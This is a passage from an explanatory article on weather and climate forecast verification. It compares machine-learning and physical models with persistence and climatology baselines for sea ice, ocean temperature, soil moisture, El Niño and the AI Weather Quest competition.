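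The table gives results for the whole Arctic in 2001–2020, with trends removed. The correlations are for the median of all the models' forecasts. Squaring a correlation gives the largest share of the year-to-year variance that the median forecast could explain after rescaling.

| Start date | Correlation of the median | Variance explained at best | Individual models against damped persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
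| 1 June | 0.79 | 62% | nearly all better |
| 1 July | 0.86 | 74% | nearly all better |
| 1 August | 0.92 | 85% | slightly more than half better |
| 1 September | 0.99 | 98% | most worse |

On 1 September the baseline had a correlation of 0.98 with the month's average extent. Most models did worse, although they could in principle have used the same satellite data. Bushuk and colleagues suggest that the dynamical models started with inaccurate ice cover or drifted from their starting state, and that some statistical models used monthly averages instead of the latest day's data. When the team built or scored the baseline with a different satellite product, its correlation dropped to 0.95 or 0.96, so the median's lead of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful.

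The June and July results are more encouraging. Damped persistence is weak that early, and nearly every model beat it, so those models must have used other information, such as ice thickness or the effect of early melting. With only 20 years of data, however, a measured correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

Statistical models that included ocean or atmospheric data tended to do worse than those that used only ice data, possibly because four decades of Septembers are too few to fit many predictors. Human judgement did even worse in an office pool of US scientists, whose forecasts, collected every 1 June, had a correlation of −0.39 with the detrended outcomes over 2008–2021.

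### Regions and extreme years

How hard the sea ice baseline is to beat depends on the size of the area. For single grid cells, damped persistence lost accuracy quickly as lead time grew, and seven systems beat it even in forecasts started on 1 September. Wind can push ice from one cell to the next within days without changing the total, so forecasting early September's weather improves local ice forecasts but hardly helps with the Arctic total.

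Most models beat damped persistence in the seas off Alaska, Siberia and Canada when forecasts started in June, July and August. In the Atlantic sector, forecasts started on 1 August were clearly worse than damped persistence. Ice extent there depends partly on how much ice drifts out of the central Arctic, which is hard to predict. A shipping company in the Barents Sea therefore cannot infer from a positive result for the whole Arctic that a model is better than the latest satellite map.

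The models made their largest errors in 1996, when there was an unusually large amount of ice, and in 2007 and 2012, when there was unusually little. Bushuk and colleagues point out that the baselines had even larger errors in those years, so the models also improved on them most then. Earlier researchers had treated such years as failures.

Any forecast with some skill should show this pattern, because choosing years by their outcome disadvantages the trend line, just as choosing heatwaves disadvantages climatology. If anomalies are normally distributed and a correctly damped forecast has a correlation of 0.79 with the outcome, its expected squared error for an outcome two standard deviations from the trend is $0.80s^2$, compared with $4s^2$ for the trend line. For an outcome only half a standard deviation away, the forecast is slightly worse, with an expected squared error of $0.27s^2$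 compared with $0.25s^2$ for the trend line. The added value in 2007 and 2012 counters the claim that the models failed, but it is not evidence that they were especially good at extremes.

The hindcasts probably overstate the models' skill somewhat. Teams volunteered their systems, often after using the same years to improve them, and some corrected biases with averages that included later years. Forecasts issued in real time have scored lower.

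### Ocean temperature up to 30 days ahead

Nowak, Koldunov and colleagues (2026), in *HClimRep-Ocean*, scored a machine-learning ocean model against simple persistence, damped anomaly persistence and climatology. They trained it on 209 years of output from a climate simulation and tested it on the following year with 329 forecasts of 30 days each. The model received the state of the atmosphere only at the start of each forecast.

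The table gives global root-mean-square errors for sea-surface temperature. The errors for damped persistence and the model are published values. The other three are estimates based on the published skill scores, the day when the model's error reached that of climatology, and the error formulas with the study's damping factors of 0.60 at 15 days and 0.43 at 30 days.

| Forecast | Error at 15 days (°C) | Error at 30 days (°C) |
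|---|---|---|
| Simple persistence | about 0.88 | about 1.39 |
| Climatology | about 0.67 | about 0.67 |
| Undamped anomaly persistence | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |
| Damped anomaly persistence | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Machine-learning model | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The model's 30-day skill score, based on the ratio of root-mean-square errors, was 0.50 against simple persistence and −0.17 against damped anomaly persistence. Damped anomaly persistence beat the model at every lead time. Based on the estimates in the table, even undamped anomaly persistence would have roughly tied with the model.

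Seasonal change explains most of the difference. At 30 days, the error of simple persistence was about twice that of climatology. Unrelated anomalies alone would raise the ratio to only 1.41, so the change in the climatological average must have supplied much of the error. Simple persistence is therefore a poor baseline for sea surface temperature after a week or two, even though the anomalies last. In a small test of the formulas, they predicted the published errors of damped persistence to within 0.01 °C from the two damping factors and climatology's error.

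Nowak and colleagues deliberately made the damped baseline hard to beat by choosing its decay time on the test year. They tried eight values between 3 and 30 days, and 30 days worked best for temperature. A longer decay time, or one that varied by location, might have made the baseline even harder to beat.

The team withheld the weather to measure how much of the future the ocean's own state determines. Surface temperature depends heavily on winds and sunshine over the following weeks, and without them a model can do little more than let the initial anomaly fade. A system with a good two-week weather forecast should do better, so the comparison does not show that ocean models in general perform worse than damped persistence. The comparison also used a simulated ocean as the "truth", which may be more or less persistent than the real one.

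Ocean currents gave the opposite result. Their anomalies had a damping factor of only 0.13 after a fortnight, so damped persistence was barely better than climatology. The model beat damped persistence by 18% at 15 days near the surface and by 48% at a depth of 95 metres. Currents change quickly at any one place, but much of that change comes from the ocean's own motion, which the model had learned to predict. A variable can therefore be predictable even when its anomalies fade too quickly for persistence to forecast it well.

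At a depth of 450 metres, where anomalies last for months, simple persistence of temperature was much more accurate than the model. The model's skill score against persistence at 15 days was −0.65. The model still beat climatology at this depth. Little of the seasonal cycle reaches that far down, so anomaly persistence should do about as well as simple persistence.

At the surface in the northern hemisphere, the model's error at 15 days was 0.52 °C for forecasts started in winter and 0.99 °C for those started in summer. The southern hemisphere had the same pattern six months later. Nowak and colleagues attribute the larger summer error to the surface layer, which is shallow in summer and responds quickly to the weather. Compared with climatology, the model did best in the tropics and worst in the Arctic, where its skill score averaged −0.82.

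### Marine heatwaves

A marine heatwave is a period of unusually warm sea, often defined as a temperature above the 90th percentile for the place and time of year. Seasonal hindcasts for 1991–2020 from six climate models had skill at forecasting heatwaves up to a year ahead in the eastern tropical Pacific, but at most two months ahead in the Mediterranean and the Gulf Stream. This skill was measured against chance. It was highest where heatwaves last longest, and anomaly persistence should also do best there, so the scores do not show how much the models improved on persistence. Amaya notes in a lecture that researchers often do compare seasonal ocean forecasts with damped persistence.

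*Accurate Mediterranean Sea forecasting via graph-based deep learning* (2025) tested whether forecasts at shorter lead times could identify days above the 90th percentile. Both a machine-learning model, which forecast up to 15 days ahead, and the region's operational physical model, which forecast up to 10 days ahead, clearly beat simple persistence.

The threshold changes with the date, however, which puts simple persistence at a disadvantage in spring. Suppose the sea is 0.5 °C above the threshold today and the threshold rises by 1 °C over the next ten days. Simple persistence then forecasts that the heat will end, even if the sea warms at the normal rate and its anomaly stays the same. In autumn, when the threshold falls, simple persistence produces false alarms. Anomaly persistence would avoid both mistakes, so beating it would be better evidence of skill.

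In *A Study on Monthly Marine Heatwave Forecasts in New Zealand* (2025), neural networks forecasting one month ahead did not beat persistence of the temperature anomaly at several sites, including the Bay of Plenty, Cook Strait and the Hauraki Gulf. Across all sites, persistence ranked among the three best methods for forecasting heatwaves, but not for forecasting the anomaly itself.

Damping may explain that contrast. A network trained to minimise squared error shrinks its forecasts towards normal, which reduces the average error but makes forecasts of extremes rare. If anomalies are normally distributed and a heatwave is an anomaly above the 90th percentile, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above normal. Undamped anomaly persistence forecasts a heatwave 10% of the time, as often as heatwaves occur. With a correlation of 0.6 between today's anomaly and the one being forecast, correctly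 damped persistence forecasts a heatwave only when today's anomaly is more than 2.13 standard deviations above normal. That happens less than 2% of the time, so the damped forecast misses most heatwaves.

For yes-or-no warnings, undamped anomaly persistence can therefore be harder to beat than damped persistence, even where damping gives a smaller squared error. Adding a spread to the damped forecast removes this problem. For example, if the starting anomaly is 1.5 standard deviations, the damped forecast is 0.9 with a spread of 0.8, which gives a 32% chance of a heatwave instead of the usual 10%.

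### Soil moisture in Europe

In *Skillful Data-Driven Subseasonal Soil Moisture Forecasting*, Otero, Özer and colleagues (2026) forecast the five-day average water content of the top metre of European soil. They trained a machine-learning model, SMCast, on data from 1980–2015 and tested it on 2021 and 2022. The table gives mean absolute errors over the first 45 days, in cubic metres of water per cubic metre of soil. An error of 0.01 corresponds to 10 millimetres of water.

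| Forecast | Error (m³/m³) | Skill score against climatology |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, uncorrected | 0.0843 | −1.35 |
| Climatology | 0.0358 | 0 |
| ECMWF, bias-corrected | 0.0197 | 0.45 |
| Simple persistence | 0.0172 | 0.52 |
| SMCast | 0.0134 | 0.63 |

Simple persistence, which leaves the latest value unchanged, had less than half the error of climatology and was more accurate than the corrected ECMWF forecasts. Comparing those forecasts only with climatology would hide this, because it gives them a skill score of 0.45.

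Some of ECMWF's disadvantage comes from how the test was set up. The forecasts were scored against ERA5, a reconstruction of past conditions that combines a model with measurements. Persistence and SMCast started from ERA5 soil moisture, while the ECMWF forecasts had a strong wet bias relative to it. Each correction for this bias used a single year of forecasts. ECMWF's soil data were also much coarser than the grid used for scoring. Climatology was at a disadvantage too, because it was based on 1980–2015 and the test included the severe drought of 2022.

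SMCast itself depends on persistence. Otero and colleagues trained it to predict the change in soil moisture from the latest value, then added that change to the latest value to get the forecast. When they trained the same network to predict soil moisture directly, its error was 0.0183, higher than the error from leaving the latest value unchanged.

### Physical units and standardized anomalies

The result changed when Otero and colleagues trained the model on standardized anomalies, which are anomalies divided by the standard deviation for the place and time of year. They compared each version of the model with persistence of its own variable, using all start dates in the test years and lead times up to 50 days.

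| Lead time | Gain over persistence, physical units | Gain over persistence, standardized anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 days | 4% | −0.7% |
| 21–25 days | 13% | −0.2% |
| 46–50 days | 22% | −0.1% |
| Average | 15% | −0.2% |

Otero and colleagues conclude that anomalies are a poor target for this kind of training. They believe that subtracting the climatology and standardizing the result removes large-scale structure and narrows the range of values, leaving the network too little signal to predict changes.

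The two columns also use different baselines, which may explain part of the gap. In physical units the baseline is simple persistence, which ignores the seasonal cycle. European soils typically dry out from spring to late summer and become wetter in autumn and winter, so a network can beat simple persistence just by learning this cycle. The other baseline, persistence of a standardized anomaly, already includes it. This explanation is an inference that the study did not test.

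A rough calculation shows that seasonal change could be large enough to explain the whole improvement at 46–50 days. A 22% reduction in error is a 39% reduction in squared error. For seasonal change alone to produce this, the climatological average would have to change by about 24 millimetres over that time (root mean square across starting dates). A smooth annual cycle with a range of about 85 millimetres would do that, and such a range is plausible for the top metre of soil in much of Europe.

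The published errors give mixed support to the idea that seasonal change adds to the error of persistence. From days 21–25 to days 46–50, the error grew by 44% in physical units but by only 28% for standardized anomalies. Seasonal change would produce this difference, because the seasonal part of the error keeps growing while the anomaly part levels off. Over the first 25 days, though, the standardized error grew faster. The two measures also weight dry and wet regions differently, so comparing them does not isolate the seasonal part.

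The seasonal cycle cannot explain why the anomaly version gained nothing. At 46–50 days, persistence of the standardized anomaly had a mean absolute error of 0.80. If the anomalies were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, their correlation was about 0.5, and correct damping alone would have cut the error by 13%. With a standard deviation of 1.2, which the drought makes more likely, damping would still have cut it by about 9%. The network could have learned damping from the latest anomaly, but its error almost matched persistence at every lead time, so it probably forecast almost no change. With 60 days of input instead of 90, it gained 3.4%. Its failure looks at least partly like a training problem, which fits Otero and colleagues' explanation better than the seasonal one.

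Comparing SMCast with anomaly persistence in physical units would distinguish between the two explanations. This baseline needs only the latest anomaly and the climatology the study had already computed. If SMCast kept most of its 15% gain against that baseline, the seasonal cycle would explain little of the gain. Damped anomaly persistence would be even harder to beat, particularly beyond a month.

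SMCast's probability forecasts had a better CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble at every lead time, but they were compared with only one simple baseline, climatology, as in the European river-flow study by Shams Eddin and colleagues.

The drought warnings had no persistence baseline either. Otero and colleagues scored forecasts of soil moisture below the 20th percentile for the time of year using the critical success index (hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms). SMCast scored 0.81 for days 1–5 and 0.46 for days 41–45, compared with 0.51 and 0.41 for corrected ECMWF forecasts. Dry soil tends to stay dry, so a forecast that simply continued existing droughts would also have got some of these hits.

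In a flash drought, soil dries out within weeks. The study's main definition requires soil moisture to fall from above the 40th percentile to below the 20th. Persistence of the percentile can never forecast such a fall, so it scores zero. SMCast scored about 0.05, with roughly four false alarms for every correct warning. This is better than persistence, but too unreliable to be of much use to a farmer making plans.

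## Forecasts scored in real time

If a developer tests 20 unrelated and useless versions of a model against 20 past winters, the best version will, on average, have a correlation of about 0.4 with the outcomes. Its expected correlation with future winters is still zero. Issuing forecasts before the event rules out this kind of tuning, because nobody can pick the version that best fits an outcome that hasn't happened.

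El Niño forecasts in the 1990s showed why real-time scoring matters. An assessment of five models for 1982–1993 reported correlations of about 0.65 with tropical Pacific temperatures two seasons ahead, or about 40% of the variance. Persistence of the latest monthly anomaly explained only 5%. But part of the evidence for the three physical models came from four years of hindcasts. In June 1994, nearly all published models indicated that no El Niño was coming, but an El Niño developed within half a year. The one model that had forecast the warming then forecast a very strong El Niño for 1996, when conditions stayed neutral. Knaff and Landsea recount these failures and quote the assessment's warning that "there is no substitute for real-time forecasting".

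### A harder baseline for El Niño

Knaff and Landsea also argued that anomaly persistence was too easy to beat. The eastern equatorial Pacific was 2.03 °C warmer than normal in September 1987 and 0.75 °C warmer in January 1988. Within a few months a strong La Niña, the cold counterpart of El Niño, had developed. Any model that forecast a return to normal would have beaten the persisted January anomaly, but so would a forecast that continued the cooling already under way.

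Their alternative, ENSO-CLIPER, is a set of regressions on the current state, the recent trend and the season. (ENSO is the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, the irregular cycle between El Niño and La Niña.) It forecasts five indices: the sea temperature anomaly in four regions of the equatorial Pacific, and the Southern Oscillation index, which compares air pressure at Tahiti and Darwin. Each index has a separate equation for each of 12 starting months and eight lead times, which makes 480 equations. Each equation could draw on 14 candidate predictors:

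- the average of the index itself over the last one, three or five months
- the change in that index over the same three periods
- the three-month average and three-month change of each of the other four indices.

A predictor stayed in the equation only if it was significant at the 95% level and added at least 2.5% to the variance explained. To limit overfitting, an equation could contain only one of the three averages of its own index and only one of the three changes. If no candidate qualified, the forecast was climatology. Knaff and Landsea fitted the equations to 43 years of data from 1950 to 1994, and 411 equations kept at least one predictor.

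Two of the equations for forecasts issued on 1 January show how the method changes with lead time. They are for Niño 3.4, a region of the central and eastern equatorial Pacific:

$$\text{January–March} = 0.07 + 0.69\,T_1$$

$$\text{October–December} = 0.04 - 0.90\,T_3 + 2.43\,W$$

Here $T_1$ is the December anomaly, $T_3$ is the average anomaly for October to December, and $W$ is the latest three-month change in the region to the west. The equation for January–March is damped anomaly persistence with a small constant. The equation for the following October–December reverses the sign of the anomaly. If the past three months averaged 1 °C above normal and the western region did not change, the forecast is 0.86 °C below normal. El Niño events tend to peak around the end of the year, and La Niña often follows, so the correlation and the best multiplier over this interval are both negative.

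Averaged over all starting months, Knaff and Landsea expected ENSO-CLIPER to explain 81% of the variance in Niño 3.4 at 0–2 months ahead, 55% at 3–5 months and 34% at 6–8 months. For persistence the figures were 74%, 34% and 7%. The 8% listed for persistence at 18–20 months is the square of a negative correlation, −0.29, so persisting the anomaly that far ahead would do much worse than climatology.

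Those expected values include a reduction for overfitting, but it is probably too small because it depends on how many predictors an equation kept, not how many were tried. If 14 useless candidates were independent, there would be a 51% chance of at least one passing a 95% test. The real candidates overlap a good deal, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. In forecasts for 1993–1996, years not used in the fitting, ENSO-CLIPER lost somewhat more accuracy than expected. It still matched or beat five other models in most comparisons, although each comparison had at most 13 forecasts and all the models did badly.

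### The 1997–98 El Niño

On 1 December 1996, ENSO-CLIPER forecast a moderate El Niño for late 1997 and early 1998. The El Niño that developed was very strong, and it was the first major event that many groups had tried to forecast in real time. In *How Much Skill Was There in Forecasting the Very Strong 1997–98 El Niño?*, Landsea and Knaff (2000) compared 12 models with ENSO-CLIPER over seven consecutive seasons, from just before the event to just after it. They had fixed the ENSO-CLIPER equations beforehand, so the baseline forecasts did not benefit from hindsight either.

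The table gives root-mean-square errors in °C for Niño 3.4. Canonical correlation analysis is a statistical method that links patterns in past data. The constructed analogue, also statistical, combines past years to resemble the present. The last row is for the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction's physical model of the ocean and atmosphere, which forecast only up to 8 months ahead.

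| Forecast | 0–2 months | 3–5 months | 6–8 months | 9–11 months | 12–14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly persistence | 1.19 | 1.96 | 2.06 | 2.12 | 1.98 |
| ENSO-CLIPER | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.06 | 1.38 | 1.48 |
| Canonical correlation analysis | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| Constructed analogue | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| US physical model | 0.48 | 0.82 | 1.11 | – | – |

No model had a smaller error than ENSO-CLIPER up to 8 months ahead. At 9–14 months, both statistical methods in the table had smaller errors than ENSO-CLIPER, as did one physical model that forecast the eastern Pacific, by about 5%. By then every model's error was above 1 °C, the limit that Landsea and Knaff set for a useful forecast of Niño 3.4.

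At 6–8 months, the US physical model had a squared-error skill score of 0.71 against anomaly persistence and −0.10 against ENSO-CLIPER. It forecast the onset best at that lead time, with an error 31% below ENSO-CLIPER's, but its error for the decay was 1.43 °C, compared with ENSO-CLIPER's 0.41 °C. A widely read 1998 news report in *Science*, headlined "Models win big in forecasting El Niño", relied on an analysis of the onset alone. No model forecast both the onset and the decay well at 6–8 months, and all of them, including ENSO-CLIPER, underestimated the peak by at least half.

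One event is weak evidence for ranking models. Even if the seven forecasts at each lead time were independent, the standard error of a root-mean-square error would be about 27%, and the US model's error was only 5% larger than ENSO-CLIPER's at 6–8 months. The scores for the onset and the decay are based on two forecasts each. The period also makes persistence look worse than it usually is, because it starts just before a large event and ends just after it, and persistence cannot forecast the start or end of an event.

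Landsea and Knaff call their findings rough indications, yet they conclude that there was "essentially no skill" up to 8 months ahead and suggest that forecasting centres reconsider what they spend on physical models. The data support the weaker claim that none of these models had yet been shown to beat an inexpensive regression at those lead times. The same result for 1993–1996 makes that claim fairly solid for the 1990s, but it provides little evidence about later models.

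### Does persistence count as skill?

National weather services correctly forecast many effects of the 1997–98 El Niño half a year ahead, such as a wet, stormy winter in the southern United States. Landsea and Knaff credit this to the tendency of El Niño events, once under way, to last into the northern winter. A farmer could use the warning whether it came from a supercomputer model or from a reading of the current ocean temperature, so it seems odd to say persistence has no skill. Any model that starts from today's ocean also includes persistence, so subtracting it leaves only part of the forecast's value to her.

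Landsea and Knaff separate usefulness from skill. They call a forecast useful if its error is small enough to tell, say, a strong El Niño from a moderate one, and skilful if it beats ENSO-CLIPER. Over the whole event, seven models and ENSO-CLIPER were useful up to 5 months ahead, but none of the seven was skilful.

They also acknowledge the objection that ENSO-CLIPER is more than climatology and persistence, because it can carry an anomaly from one part of the Pacific to another. They answer that it only reproduces the average course of past events and is simpler than any physical model. That is reasonable, though a regression that picks from 14 candidate predictors is nearly too complex to call naive.

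Reporting skill against both climatology and ENSO-CLIPER resolves much of the dispute. If a model explains 60% of the variance at 3–5 months, ENSO-CLIPER explains 55%, and both forecasts have the right amplitude, the model's skill score is 0.60 against climatology but only 0.11 against ENSO-CLIPER. The farmer, whose alternative is to plan for a normal winter, should use the first score, while a government deciding whether to pay for the model should use the second.

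### September sea ice, 2008–2022

Sea ice forecasters have a longer real-time record. After the record low of 2007, Arctic researchers set up the Sea Ice Outlook, which collects forecasts of September ice extent at the start of June, July and August. By 2022 it had received 1,294 forecasts, based on physical models, statistical models or experts' guesses. Blanchard-Wrigglesworth, Bushuk and colleagues (2023), in *Forecast Skill of the Arctic Sea Ice Outlook 2008–2022*, compared these with damped anomaly persistence around a linear trend, calculated each year from earlier years only.

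The median of the June forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 0.48 million km², slightly better than the damped baseline. The July and August medians, with errors of 0.52 and 0.36 million km², did not beat it. Individual models did worse than the median. Their typical error fell from about 0.7 million km² in June to 0.5 in August, while the baseline's fell from about 0.6 to 0.4.

With 15 Septembers, the standard error of each figure is about 18%, so the June median's small lead could be luck. Chance probably also explains why the July median did worse than the June median despite an extra month of observations.

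Combining the forecasts helped because some of their errors cancelled. In both June and August, the median's squared error was about half that of a typical individual forecast. The half that remained was roughly the error that all the forecasts shared, and some of it came from summer weather that nobody could have predicted in June. A measure of the summer's air-pressure pattern explains up to about 30% of the variance in the June median's error. The half that cancelled came from differences between the models. Blanchard-Wrigglesworth (2015) had found in *Have We Entered a Period of Inherently Low Predictability?* that the physical models predicted each other as poorly as they predicted the ice.

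The Outlook forecasts also followed the previous year's ice. The median forecast had a correlation of 0.27 with the ice in the September being forecast and 0.86 with the ice in the September before. Forecasters seem to have unintentionally used a kind of persistence over the wrong interval, and no one has found a satisfactory explanation. With the trend removed, the correlation between one September and the next is only 0.13, so persisting last year's anomaly at full strength would give a squared error 1.74 times that of the trend line.

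In 2021 the Outlook added forecasts from early September, when the month's average extent should be easy to predict. A simple ensemble took the extent on 31 August and added the daily changes seen in each September since 1987. This put the 2021 average between 4.9 and 5.4 million km², and the outcome was 4.91. Fifteen of the 20 submitted forecasts were below that range, and would have needed a record loss of ice during September to be correct. Inaccurate starting ice and outdated data probably caused these low forecasts, as well as the weak hindcasts from 1 September.

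Some teams also submitted maps of the probability of ice. The average of all the maps clearly beat a map based on each location's trend, although the typical individual map did not. The comparison had no persistence baseline, so it can't show whether the average map improved on carrying the initial ice-edge anomaly forward.

### A baseline entered in advance

In June 2020 the European research project APPLICATE submitted damped anomaly persistence to the Outlook as a forecast in its own right, alongside four from its physical models. Massonnet, Ponsoni and colleagues (2020) describe the method in *APPLICATE-benchmark Sea Ice Outlook 2020*. The method resembles the hindcast baseline of Bushuk and colleagues, but it forecasts each day separately, uses curved trends fitted to 1979–2019, and leaves out the ratio of the standard deviations. The daily forecasts for September averaged 4.01 million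 km², with a 1% chance of breaking the 2012 record low.

The team then used the method to forecast each year from 1991 to 2019, using only data from earlier years. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.8 with the outcomes, but only 0.15 after the team removed the trends, so on 1 June this baseline captures little more than the trend.

The hindcasts also showed that the forecast's range of uncertainty was far too narrow. The team had counted only the uncertainty in the fitted trend, which leaves out the random part of the error, $(1-r^2)s^2$. That part is nearly the whole error when $r$ is small. To correct this, they regressed past outcomes on past forecasts. The new forecast was 4.51 million km² with a standard deviation of 0.66, and the chance of a record low rose to 7.5%. September 2020 averaged 3.92 million km². The uncorrected forecast was much closer, but the outcome was within one standard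 deviation of the corrected one, and a single year cannot show which version is better.

Submitting the baseline in advance, rather than calculating it later, prevents anyone from choosing the version that suits the result. It also restricts the baseline to the same preliminary data as the other forecasts.

### Why the hindcasts looked better

Nearly all models beat damped persistence in the hindcasts started on 1 June that Bushuk and colleagues collected, but individual models generally did not beat it in the real-time Outlook. Both studies calculated the baseline in almost the same way, using only earlier years, so the difference must come mostly from the models.

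Bushuk and colleagues considered seven explanations for the gap. They ruled out a difference in years, because the gap remains when both sets cover 2008–2021. A decline in the ice's predictability is unlikely, because the hindcast errors have no clear trend. They think the most likely causes are the selection of models, better bias correction in the hindcasts, and systematic differences in how forecasters make the two kinds of forecast.

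Selection matters because teams volunteered for the hindcast study, and those with good results had more reason to volunteer. If 30 equally good systems had measured errors that differed by chance with a standard deviation of 10%, and only the better half took part, their average error would look about 8% smaller than it really is. In contrast, anyone could enter the Outlook without having tested a method. Most of the gap comes from 2008–2014, when the Outlook had fewer entries and a notable share of them were experts' guesses.

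Hindcasts also use better data than real-time forecasts. Ocean temperatures measured from ships may arrive too late for a real-time forecast, and live satellite data have not gone through full quality control. The cleanest test would compare one system's hindcasts with its own real-time forecasts, but few groups have kept the same system for more than five years.

The real skill of today's best systems is probably between the Outlook record and the hindcast record, because the Outlook includes weak methods that no forecasting centre would rely on and the hindcasts benefit from advantages that no forecaster has in June. The Outlook could fix part of this problem by accepting only systems with tested hindcasts and requiring bias correction.

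### The AI Weather Quest

The main open real-time test of forecasts three and four weeks ahead is the AI Weather Quest, a competition for machine-learning forecasts that ECMWF has run since August 2025. Every week, teams submit probabilities for temperature and rainfall over land and for sea-level pressure worldwide, covering days 19–25 and days 26–32.

The probabilities refer to five categories that were equally likely in the past. According to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, the category boundaries come from 100 past values for each place, taken from the target date and the dates two and four days either side of it in each of the previous 20 years. Climatology assigns 20% to every category, and the competition uses RPSS to score each forecast against it. For a whole season, ECMWF adds up the scores for all weeks and places before dividing, which avoids the distortions of averaging ratios.

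*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models beat climatology (a 20% chance for every category) at both lead times in autumn 2025, averaged over the three variables. Seven did so the following winter. According to ECMWF's *DJF Awards presentation* (2026), 18 teams had submitted enough forecasts to qualify that winter, so the other 11 did not.

MicroDuet, the leading model in both seasons, uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's ensemble forecasts. It was significantly better than ECMWF's ensemble for all three variables at both lead times. The best models that did not start from a physical forecast were significantly better than the ensemble only for rain.

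Talib and colleagues took the rise from five to seven as a sign that teams were improving their systems, but a later analysis in ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) suggests that new entrants explain it. Among models that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks, the number beating climatology stayed fairly stable. Participation grew from 35 teams in autumn 2025 (ECMWF, *SON Awards Webinar*, 2025) to more than 45 over the first year (ECMWF newsletter). ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* page lists CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as top scorers for spring 2026, of which only CMAandFDU had also been a top scorer in autumn.

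Real-time submission still allows some selection, because each team can enter up to three models and the leaderboard ranks the team by its best one. If the three models are equally good and their scores vary independently by chance, the best score will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the models' long-run value. The advantage is smaller for models that correct the same ECMWF forecast, because their scores vary together.

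The scores are not corrected for ensemble size, which puts small physical ensembles at a disadvantage. ECMWF's earlier article, also called *The AI Weather Quest*, shows that with such a correction the Korean and Japanese systems score better than climatology for temperature and pressure. For rain, most physical systems still score worse than climatology.

### Persistence at three and four weeks

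The Quest's leaderboards measure skill against climatology and list several physical models for comparison. ECMWF also plans to add an average of the machine-learning models. None of these is a persistence forecast, so readers cannot tell from a positive score whether a model does better than repeating the latest observations. Guan and colleagues used data from recent weeks to forecast the same targets, but as part of their correction, Persistence++, rather than as a separate baseline.

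By a rough calculation, correctly damped anomaly persistence has an RPSS of about $0.57r^2$ with five equal categories, if anomalies are normally distributed and the latest week has a modest correlation $r$ with the target week. A correlation of 0.2 gives an RPSS of 0.02. The correlation would have to be about 0.35–0.42 to match the 0.07–0.10 that ECMWF's bias-corrected ensemble scored for land temperature in 2016–2024. Temperature anomalies over most land probably do not persist that strongly for three or four weeks, so the best models would likely keep most of their lead against this baseline.

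The result for sea-level pressure is less certain, because the score includes the tropical oceans, where some anomalies last for months. ECMWF found especially strong skill during the ENSO event of 2026 and during recent heatwaves outside the tropics. Persistence should also do unusually well at such times, so the previous week's observations may have been enough to provide some of the models' extra skill.

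The test would be easy to run because ECMWF publishes the submitted forecasts, the category boundaries and the scoring code. Anyone could fit the multipliers to data from before August 2025 and score the baseline on the same weeks. For example, where the correlation is 0.3 and the latest week was one standard deviation warmer than normal, the baseline would give the warmest category a 29% probability and the coldest 12%. A team could also enter the baseline in the competition, as APPLICATE did for sea ice.
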